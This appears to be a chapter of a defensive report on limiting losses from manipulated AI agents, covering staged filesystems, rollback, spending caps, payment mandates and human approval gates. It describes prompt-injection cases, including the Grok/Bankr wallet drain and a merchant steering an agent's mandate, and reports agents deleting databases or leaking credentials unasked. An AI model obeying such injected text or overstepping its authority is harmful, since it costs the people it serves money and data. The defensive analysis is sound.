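### A filesystem that holds changes back

The same researchers built YoloFS, which combines staging with snapshots. It sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent edits, renames or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and shows the agent the files as if the change had been made. The real files don't change until the user commits the session, and the agent can't commit its own changes.

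YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists every file the command changed. If a tool that should only check code style deletes two source files, the agent can see this in the list, return to the previous snapshot and try another tool. YoloFS prompts the user before a program reads from a sensitive location.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS, let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine file tasks, the success rate was 99 percent with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and YoloFS interrupted the user less than half as often.

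The three missed cases matter most for manipulation, because an attacker would try to make every change look as harmless as these did. In one, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. In another, an installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, and the agent judged the result safe. When the agent misses a change like these, the user's review would be the only remaining check, and it would have to cover projects far larger than the test projects of 10 to 41 lines.

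### Agents that roll back their own work

Few agent systems have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works. These mechanisms differ in what triggers the rollback, which largely determines whether they would help after an attack.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of agents. In its example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, each flight, hotel and train booking is paired with a cancellation. The software records which bookings depend on which, so if one fails, it can cancel only the affected bookings and replan that part of the trip.

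SagaLLM's experiments tested planning with models available in March 2025. In one, a relative's flight was delayed by three hours on the day of a family's Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, breaking two explicit rules. To prevent such errors, SagaLLM stores the rules and each person's whereabouts outside the conversation and has separate agents check the plan. The experiments show the value of good records, but not how often cancellations succeed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* also criticizes SagaLLM for having a language model choose each compensating action and its inputs, since an error could cancel the wrong booking. A shop whose agent has five tools could avoid this by specifying in code how to undo each tool's action.

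*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud computing systems by dividing the work among agents that detect, diagnose and fix problems. As Kang and colleagues describe it, an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and each attempted repair runs as a transaction. If a severity measure shows that the repair has made matters worse, the undo agent reverses the stacked actions. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review.

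A severity score is a sensible trigger when the danger is a failed repair, but it would probably miss data theft, because copying a customer database leaves every server running normally.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to undo its work. It saves the agent's conversation and working files together at every step. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier step, restore both and continue with a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. When the researchers resumed 50 failed runs from the point of failure, the agent recovered in 30 percent of them with AgentRewind and 8 percent without.

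Restoring the exact earlier state can work better than repairing the damage. In one task, the agent had to catalogue a set of image files, including six that were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. Without AgentRewind, the agent made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals and the task failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier work and finished the task.

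When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, the agent's success rate fell to 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for an agent that never rewound. The restored conversation no longer matched the files. The same mismatch could arise with effects outside the files, such as network requests, which AgentRewind can't undo. If a shop rewinds its agent to 10:00 and a refund went out at 10:05, the agent may not know about the refund and could send it again.

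These results measure how often agents complete their tasks, and none of the systems faced an attacker. A manipulated agent has little reason to ask for a rollback, since the action looks correct to it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds scheduled reviews by a separate model, which can order a rollback without the agent requesting one. The method improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. It also filters what the agent may remember afterwards, because facts from the abandoned attempt may no longer hold. This filter would also matter under attack, because a carried-over note such as "the manager approved this refund" could preserve the attacker's false claim even after the rollback removed the attacker's email.

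### Undoing a change after others have worked

Restoring an old version of a file is simple when nothing else has changed since. Waghmare and Sufi used four small text files to test three ways of undoing an agent's edit after a colleague had edited the same file. The first method restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved original to separate the agent's changes from later ones. Each method gave the same result on all four files.

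| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored it | Restored it | Restored it |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

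Leaving the file alone is not a recovery, but it does give a person the chance to sort out the conflict.

The built-in undo features of two common tools also failed in some cases. Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, normally reversed an agent's commit correctly. But if the agent had committed during a merge, the undo lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had made a later commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that a colleague had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

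Undoing changes to existing SQLite rows worked better, provided the old values had been saved. Waghmare and Sufi wrote an old value back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored rows that nobody else had changed and left the rest as they were. The shop could use the same rule for its agent's edits to customer records.

These experiments show that an undo command needs testing in the situations where a shop would use it. They can't establish how often recovery fails in practice, because each Git or SQLite scenario had only two test cases and none involved simultaneous edits.

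### Conditions for a real undo

Against a manipulated agent, the conditions for exact restoration need some additions. An undo then works only under five conditions:

1. The agent can't reach the saved state.
2. The shop has the authority to restore it.
3. No outsider has seen or acted on the change.
4. Restoring the old state leaves later work intact.
5. Somebody notices before the undo window closes.

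Many ordinary backups fail the first condition. Git keeps its history in a folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with everything else. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends keeping copies in separate storage. A trash folder has the same weakness if the agent can empty it. The agent's credentials should therefore give it no access to the backups or to the setting for how long the shop keeps them.

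The shop also needs the authority to restore its data, because a copy may exist that it can't use. PocketOS depended on Railway's help, so its loss was hard to recover from rather than restorable. In another forum thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway told a customer who had deleted a project that it does not restore data after "user-initiated actions". The shop's staff should hold the authority to restore, not its agent, because a restore can also be an attack. On Railway, restoring a volume backup removes all newer backups, so an attacker could do lasting damage by getting the agent to restore last week's copy.

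The third condition rules out secrets, so only staging or a delay before disclosure can protect them. Railway's point-in-time recovery is a good model for the fourth. It creates a second database as it stood at a chosen moment and leaves the current one running, so staff can copy back the damaged rows without losing newer orders. A shop can't be sure it can undo damage until it has practised a restore. Railway advises customers to do this and to record how long it took and how old the copy was.

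### Noticing in time

The last condition is a matter of arithmetic. If *D* is the time until somebody notices, *R* the time they need to stop or reverse the action, and *W* the undo window, the shop needs

*D* + *R* < *W*

Suppose the agent deletes the shop's customer database at 17:00 on Friday, as the staff leave, and they notice at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. A 48-hour undo window would have closed at 17:00 on Sunday, so they could no longer use it to recover the data. An undo mechanism with a window longer than 64 hours would still work.

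| Mechanism | Undo window | Monday at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an email in Gmail | 30 seconds | Too late |
| Soft deletion on Railway | 48 hours | Too late by 16 hours |
| Daily volume backup on Railway | 6 days | Still possible, if the volume exists |
| Point-in-time recovery on Railway | About 4 weeks | Still possible, if the volume exists and the shop turned it on before Friday |
| Deleted event in Google Calendar | 30 days | Still possible |

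An undo window also protects less well against attacks than against accidents. If staff notice a deletion at once during working hours and otherwise when they next arrive, a 48-hour window is too short only for deletions between Friday at 17:00 and Saturday at 09:00, which is 16 of the week's 168 hours. A random accident has about a one in ten chance of falling in that period, but an attacker who knows the shop's opening hours can choose it every time.

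A 96-hour window would cover an ordinary weekend and one with a Monday holiday, when the gap is 88 hours. But the shop would also keep data longer after a customer has asked to have it erased. The shop could instead shorten *D* by alerting someone on call whenever the agent schedules a deletion. The alert must go somewhere the agent can't reach, or a manipulated agent could remove it.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, but a missing database is hard to overlook, and less obvious changes take longer to find. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports where this was known, only later in 10 percent, and not at all in 8 percent, typically when the agent had leaked credentials. If an attacker gets the shop's agent to change the bank account for a refund due on Tuesday morning, the shop has to undo the change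 before the payment goes out, even if it keeps the old account number for a year.

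## Spending caps and rate limits

An undo window protects the shop only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the shop may never recover money paid to a fraudster. But it can cap its possible losses in advance. Permission to issue refunds doesn't limit how many the agent can issue. A transaction limit allows refunds but restricts their amount, number, rate or recipients, and code outside the model enforces it. OpenAI's comparison with a human support worker relies on such limits.

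| Limit | Example at the shop | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No refund above $50 | Ask for many refunds |
| Per period | At most $500 in refunds a day | Take up to $500 every day |
| Per recipient | At most $50 a day to one customer | Pose as many customers |
| Recipient allow-list | Refunds go only to the card that paid | Claim refunds on the attacker's own purchases |
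| Expiry | Authority to issue refunds ends at 18:00 | Act before 18:00 |
| Action budget | 20 emails an hour, five deletions a session | Do all the damage in one email or deletion |

### The loss bound

Let *C* be the most the agent can pay out in one period, and *N* the number of periods in which an attacker can act before the shop stops the agent. No single period can cost more than *C*, so

total loss ≤ *C* × *N*

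With a cap of $500 a day, three undetected days cost the shop at most $1,500. The $50 limit per refund would not bound the total loss without the daily cap, because an agent that issued a $50 refund every ten seconds would pay out $18,000 an hour. The per-refund limit is still useful because an attacker has to succeed ten times to take the full $500, and each attempt is a chance for somebody to notice.

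*N* is the number of periods, which may not match the hours elapsed. If the daily total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $500 at 23:50 and another $500 at 00:10. A 72-hour attack starting at noon on Monday touches four calendar days and can cost $2,000. A rolling limit, which totals refunds over the previous 24 hours, keeps the maximum at $1,500.

The bound also assumes that every payment counts towards the cap. If the agent can issue store credit or send replacement speakers, an attacker who has used up the refunds will ask for those instead. Fees count too. Dakota, which provides payment services for agents, counts a payment of 100 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) as 110 if it carries a fee of 10.

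Finally, the software has to check the total and update it in a single step. Suppose the shop has paid out $450 today and the agent requests two $50 refunds at the same time. If both checks read the total before the software adds either refund, both pass and the shop pays $550. A cruder safeguard is to keep only $500 in the account the agent pays from. This limits the loss even if the software miscounts, as long as nothing tops up the account automatically.

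### Many customers, one attacker

Suppose the shop had only a daily cap of $50 per customer. A fraudster with 200 false identities could take 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day, or $30,000 in three days. The same formula applies, but *C* now depends on how many identities the attacker can create. The shop can make identities more expensive by refunding only real orders, to the card that paid for them. That would deter many fraudsters, but to know its maximum loss the shop would still need an aggregate cap, which covers all customers together.

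According to Dakota's documentation, customers most often authorise more spending than they intended by confusing per-payee caps with aggregate caps. Three payees with a monthly cap of 10,000 each can receive 30,000 a month in total. Adding a fourth with the same cap raises the total to 40,000, even though the existing caps haven't changed. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* therefore requires an aggregate cap, on either the amount or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee.

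Changing a limit can also accidentally reset the spending counted against it. Dakota's customers used to change a limit by cancelling it and creating another, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Now the running total carries over, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit has 11,000 left if the limit rises to 20,000. A signer other than the one being limited must authorise the change. The shop needs a similar rule, or an attacker could persuade the agent to raise its own cap.

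### When an attacker uses up the cap

An attacker can deliberately exhaust an aggregate cap. Ten false claims just after midnight would use up the shop's $500 cap, and honest customers would get no refunds until the next day. Raising the cap to $1,000 would make this harder but double the possible loss.

A better response is to put refunds above the cap in a queue for staff. Honest customers then wait a few hours, a harm the shop can put right. Keeping the $50 cap per customer alongside the total cap prevents one person from exhausting the budget alone. Refunds that approach the total cap unusually early are a useful warning. If staff investigate and stop the agent on the first day, *N* is 1 and the loss is at most $500.

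A patient attacker would stay below the warning threshold. Taking $100 a day for 90 days yields $9,000, and the daily totals might look normal. The cap does little to prevent this, so the shop also has to compare its refunds with the goods customers returned.

### Budgets for emails and deletions

A limit of 20 emails an hour stops a manipulated agent from writing to ten thousand customers in an afternoon, but not from attaching the whole customer list to the first email. A spending cap directly limits the total amount of money lost, but to limit disclosures, the shop also has to restrict how much data each email can carry. If each email can disclose at most one customer's address, an attacker who has the 64 hours of a weekend can obtain up to 20 × 64 = 1,280 addresses, and none of those disclosures can be undone.

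A limit on deletions would be more useful if it counted the records affected rather than the requests made. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, which a limit of five deletions per session would have allowed. The limit should also apply across sessions, because an attacker could otherwise reset it by starting a new conversation.

### The Grok and Bankr loss

In May 2026 an attacker took a large sum from an agent's wallet that had no effective limit on the transfer. Bankr runs a bot that moves and trades cryptocurrency on instructions in ordinary language, including public posts on X. The bot creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users in public. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet,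 and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money.

The attacker first gave the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked wider transfer powers in Bankr's system. In a public message, the attacker then asked Grok to decode some text. Grok's reply contained a readable payment instruction addressed to Bankr's bot, which treated it as a command from the wallet's owner. On May 4 the bot sent three billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, to the attacker, who never needed the wallet's private key.

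Estimates of the tokens' value vary with their price. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them.

Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, later said that 80 percent of the funds had come back. By the OECD's range, the other 20 percent was worth $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* mentions reports that the attacker kept some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders called it theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

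This return doesn't make the transfer reversible, because neither Bankr nor the wallet's owner could take the tokens back. They got them back only because the thief chose to cooperate, perhaps because he feared prosecution. An anonymous attacker might have kept everything. The transfer wasn't compensable either, since nobody had capped the loss or arranged for anyone to cover it.

A recipient allow-list would have blocked the payment, because the attacker's address was new to the wallet. A daily cap of $500 would have cut the loss by more than 99 percent. A delay for new recipients would also have worked, but only if it came before the bot signed the transfer and somebody was watching. Bankr offered some controls, including one that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X, but they were optional. Since nobody at xAI managed the wallet, the protections would have had to be on by default.

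The power to widen an agent's authority also needs its own protection, since in this case an outsider could widen it by gifting the membership token. CryptoSlate recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok to stop one model from manipulating another, but the developers left this block out when they rewrote the bot. They have since added a stronger block, which prevents manipulation through Grok. A spending cap would also limit losses from attacks that nobody has anticipated.

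### Who can take a payment back

The same mistaken payment is easier to recover on some payment systems than on others.

| Payment | How the payer can recover the money | Who may bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Dispute it through the bank that issued the card, usually within about 120 days | The merchant, or a bank if the merchant has disappeared |
| UK bank transfer | The bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days; afterwards, a defrauded consumer can claim up to £85,000 | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
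| Confirmed blockchain transfer | Persuade the recipient to return it, or go to the police or the courts | The payer |

Neither of the first two protections was designed for agents. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder appointed may not count as unauthorised. The British reimbursement rules, introduced in October 2024, cover people whom a fraudster has tricked into paying. It is unclear whether they would cover someone whose software was tricked.

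Reversing a payment often moves the loss to somebody else. Suppose an attacker manipulates a customer's agent into ordering a speaker from a shop. The customer disputes the charge and gets the money back, but the shop has already sent the speaker and may also owe its bank a fee. An organisation that relies on card disputes to make its agent's purchases safe should count the merchant's loss as part of the harm.

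Card disputes also don't help a shop recover a refund that its support agent paid to someone who lied, because only the cardholder has the right to dispute a charge.

Blockchain transfers can also be uncertain for the seller until the network confirms them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a protocol for paying over the web. In one of x402's payment methods, a seller may deliver before the network has confirmed the transfer. If the network then drops the transfer, the seller has delivered the goods without being paid.

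### Signed spending limits

When an agent buys something, the merchant and the banks need to know what its user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, records this in digitally signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

The documentation includes a sample purchase of a pair of sneakers by an agent whose user is away. It works roughly as follows:

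1. The agent drafts an open mandate that allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant and expires after an hour.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may run, shows these terms to the user. The user approves them, and the mandate is signed.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the final order.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for $199. It contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, that ties the payment to that order.
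5. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the two mandates and releases a payment credential only if the closed one fits the open one.

A manipulated agent could still buy the wrong sneakers from that merchant unless a separate checkout mandate specified the item, but it couldn't spend $201 or pay anyone else. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant who is unsure about an order can ask the user to confirm it.

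For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. With its example values, an agent could make 12 monthly payments of up to $100.50, or $1,206 in all, but a budget of $1,000 would stop it earlier. Someone other than the agent has to keep the running total, because the agent can't be trusted to do so. The documentation defines the limit on each payment in cents, but its example is 100.50, evidently in dollars. A developer who confuses the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

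A signature proves that somebody approved the terms, but the terms may already reflect an attacker's influence. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a test system. A user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The dishonest merchant wrote in its catalogue that the purchase might need up to $80 of headroom, and it left the payee out of its quote. One of the user's agents was supposed to flag such discrepancies, but an update to its instructions had loosened that rule. Believing that the extra was a technicality, the user approved a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on the payee. The merchant then charged $80, and all the signatures were valid.

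To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted screen show the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's own limit. The mandate's cap did stop the merchant from charging $81. But a signed mandate could make the extra $30 harder to recover, because AP2 mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, and this one would support the merchant.

Allow-lists can fail because of flaws in the code that checks them. Jiang and colleagues found that AP2's Python software compares a merchant's identifier with the one on the allow-list only if both are present. Otherwise it accepts any merchant with the right name and website, which another merchant could copy. AP2's example of an allow-list gives only a name and a website.

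Repeated requests cause other errors. Jiang and colleagues reproduced a case in the Machine Payments Protocol, another system for agents, in which a payment succeeded but the seller's server failed to deliver. When the buyer's software tried again, it paid twice. In a formal model of the same protocol, a lost reply could make the software count one purchase twice against the budget, which would cut an honest agent off early. Giving each purchase a unique number, and refusing to process the same number twice, prevents both errors.

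### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard and Google introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which all sides can consult in a dispute. A draft published by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists Verifiable Intent's payment limits as allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. These limits closely match AP2's.

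In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, for very small and frequent payments between agents. Organisations set spending limits that software enforces, and Mastercard guarantees settlement across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to ordinary money. The guarantee assures sellers that they will be paid, but it doesn't help a buyer whose agent has paid the wrong seller, and Mastercard didn't explain in its announcement who would bear that loss. Disputing a payment of a fraction of a cent would cost more than it recovers, so for payments this small, the cap on total spending matters much more than any right to a reversal.

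Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect in April, initially as a pilot with selected partners. Visa's wider programme for agents combines controls in the payment network, credentials that stand in for the real card number, and purchase instructions that the consumer has approved. Unlike a limit inside the agent's own software, a limit in the network still applies if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

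There is little evidence on how well these schemes limit losses. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Jiang and colleagues identified 40 previously undocumented problems across four protocols, but they caution that these are not demonstrated weaknesses in live services. x402 alone has reported more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, but that count doesn't separate out mistaken or fraudulent payments. The shop can calculate its worst-case loss without knowing the fraud rate, but to judge whether $500 a day is too strict, it has to use its own records of honest refunds and false claims.

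## Human approval: when to ask and what people catch

If the shop caps its agent's refunds at $50 and a customer is owed $60, a staff member has to decide whether to pay. The agent's request waits at an approval gate, which stops a tool call until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Gates also cover calls that no spending cap can make safe, such as an email with a customer's invoices attached. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompted people to approve actions while the agent was running.

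The protection depends on whether the person notices a bad request. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers noticed about one in seven.

### Who approves, and what they approve

The simplest gate is to ask the user to confirm. ChatGPT, for example, can describe the email it is about to send and wait for the user to click. This makes sense when the user is also the agent's principal and knows what they wanted. At the shop, however, the person in the chat is the customer. A customer who is lying about a broken speaker will confirm the refund, so the agent has to ask the shop's staff instead.

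Approval by a second person helps when whoever made the request may be dishonest or deceived. Programmers usually have a colleague review a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, before anyone merges it. Claude Code's auto mode by default stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own pull requests, according to Anthropic's guide to the tool's permission modes. Dakota's rule that somebody else must sign off on changes to a spending limit has the same purpose.

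A person can also approve a whole plan, making one decision for a task that might otherwise need dozens. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts it. The user can let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode, review each edit, or send the plan back.

But accepting a plan in Claude Code switches the session to another mode and doesn't restrict the agent to the plan's steps. A user who approves "fix the login bug" has not considered whether the agent may delete a database table twenty minutes later. CaMeL is stricter because its plan is a program, and its interpreter runs only the calls written in it. In plan mode, Claude Code's agent also reads the project's files before it writes the plan, so text planted in those files may already have influenced the agent.

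### What current products ask about

Claude Code used to ask before most edits, commands and network requests, and it still does in Manual mode. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and later versions start in auto mode on every plan when somebody uses the terminal or the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode. Since there may be nobody to ask, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it.

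OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. These requests go to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese version of a newer guide, recommends the same setting for most tasks in the ChatGPT desktop app.

ChatGPT's agent, which operates websites through its own virtual computer, asks the user before taking "actions of consequence", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry gives checking out a shopping cart as an example. On certain sites, the user must also watch the agent work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

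| Product and setting | What the agent does without asking | When it asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reads project files and runs read-only commands | Before most edits, commands and network requests |
| Claude Code, auto mode (default in interactive use) | Most work, subject to the automated reviewer | When the user's own rules require it, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
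| Codex, default setting | Reads, edits and runs commands in the workspace | Before leaving the workspace or using the network |
| Codex's browser tool | Works on sites the user has already allowed | Before opening a new website or domain |
| ChatGPT's agent | Browses and gathers information | Before high-impact actions, such as a purchase |

Codex's sandbox boundary has an advantage under attack over a gate for actions "of consequence". The sandbox stops a call that crosses the boundary whether or not the agent treats it as risky, while the gate works only if something first recognises the consequence. But the boundary doesn't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, so the agent can overwrite an hour of unsaved work inside the workspace without approval. OpenAI reduces this risk by making the project's Git folder read-only in the default sandbox, which prevents the agent from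 deleting the saved history, but that history doesn't include uncommitted work.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as an email account. OpenAI treats an action as needing more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include emails, deletions, purchases and changes to sharing settings. The shop would want to require approval for most of the same actions, but OpenAI's list also includes editing a record, which the shop may be able to reverse easily.

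The products have been moving towards fewer prompts. Codex had an "untrusted" policy that required approval for every command that changed anything, even when the sandbox already contained the effect. OpenAI retired it on August 20, 2026, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). In a post on Codex's automated reviewer, OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page.

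### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In the article announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

Neither figure proves that people approve carelessly. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user might also approve 97 percent of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Anthropic concludes from the contrast that people read plans more closely than individual commands. The figures are consistent with that, but a direct test needs commands that people ought to reject.

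Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the other counts below follow by subtraction.

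| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Adding the testers to the reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a tired person adds very little as a final check. Two people who each catch 13.6 percent and err independently would together catch only 1 − 0.864² = 25 percent. In practice they would probably do worse, because each may assume that the other has looked carefully.

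The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers' later rate may also be lower because it overrepresents those who click through prompts quickly and so reach the fiftieth sooner.

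With this many testers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall catch rate is narrow, at about 11.5 to 15.7 percent. Whether the rate applies to people doing their own work is much less certain. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The code's owner would have more reason to look and would also know more. Wang and colleagues argue that people belong in security decisions because only the user knows what the user wanted, and Anthropic's testers had little of that private knowledge.

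Other features of the study could overstate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a harmful command look routine. And the catch rate ignores harmless commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, which is another reason for an outside team to repeat it. Even if the real catch rate were three times as high, though, people would still approve more than half of all dangerous commands.

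Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so if people kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the comparison would make approval look worse than it is.

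### How people loosen the gates

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid approval fatigue: a sandbox, which is safe but needs upkeep, and a flag that turns off every permission prompt. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62 percent had either turned prompts off at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

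These rules are often much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Wang and colleagues add that "always allow" clicks only widen an agent's authority, because the products have no principled way to narrow it again. An attacker can therefore use a permission months after the user granted it for a single task.

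Experienced users let agents run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which predates auto mode as a default, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

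Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and prefers to focus on whether people can intervene.

That is sensible advice for a coding agent whose edits can be rolled back, but it works poorly for irreversible actions, because an interruption usually comes after the action. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). The rise from 5 to 9 percent shows that experienced users still pay some attention,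 but not that they would stop an attack.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in the most complex. These are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Agents partly make up for this by asking questions. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That helps when the agent is unsure, but it may not be unsure after a customer has convinced it of a false story.

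### When a prompt is worth its cost

Asking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the interruption:

*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the call is harmful, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is the chance that the person catches it, and *k* is the burden of the interruption. This leaves out the harm done when the person wrongly refuses an honest request, which would raise the threshold for asking.

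Suppose one in 200 of the shop's emails with invoices attached would go to an impostor, and each such mistake costs $150. The expected harm is then $0.75 per email. Each request takes half a minute of a clerk's time, which costs the shop $0.25, so asking is worthwhile only if the clerk catches at least a third of the impostors. At the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, asking prevents about $0.10 of harm, less than half of what it costs. If the clerk could see that the address was new and caught 80 percent, asking would prevent $0.60 of harm. For this email, the shop should either give the clerk better information or use another protection, such as a check through the customer's old address.

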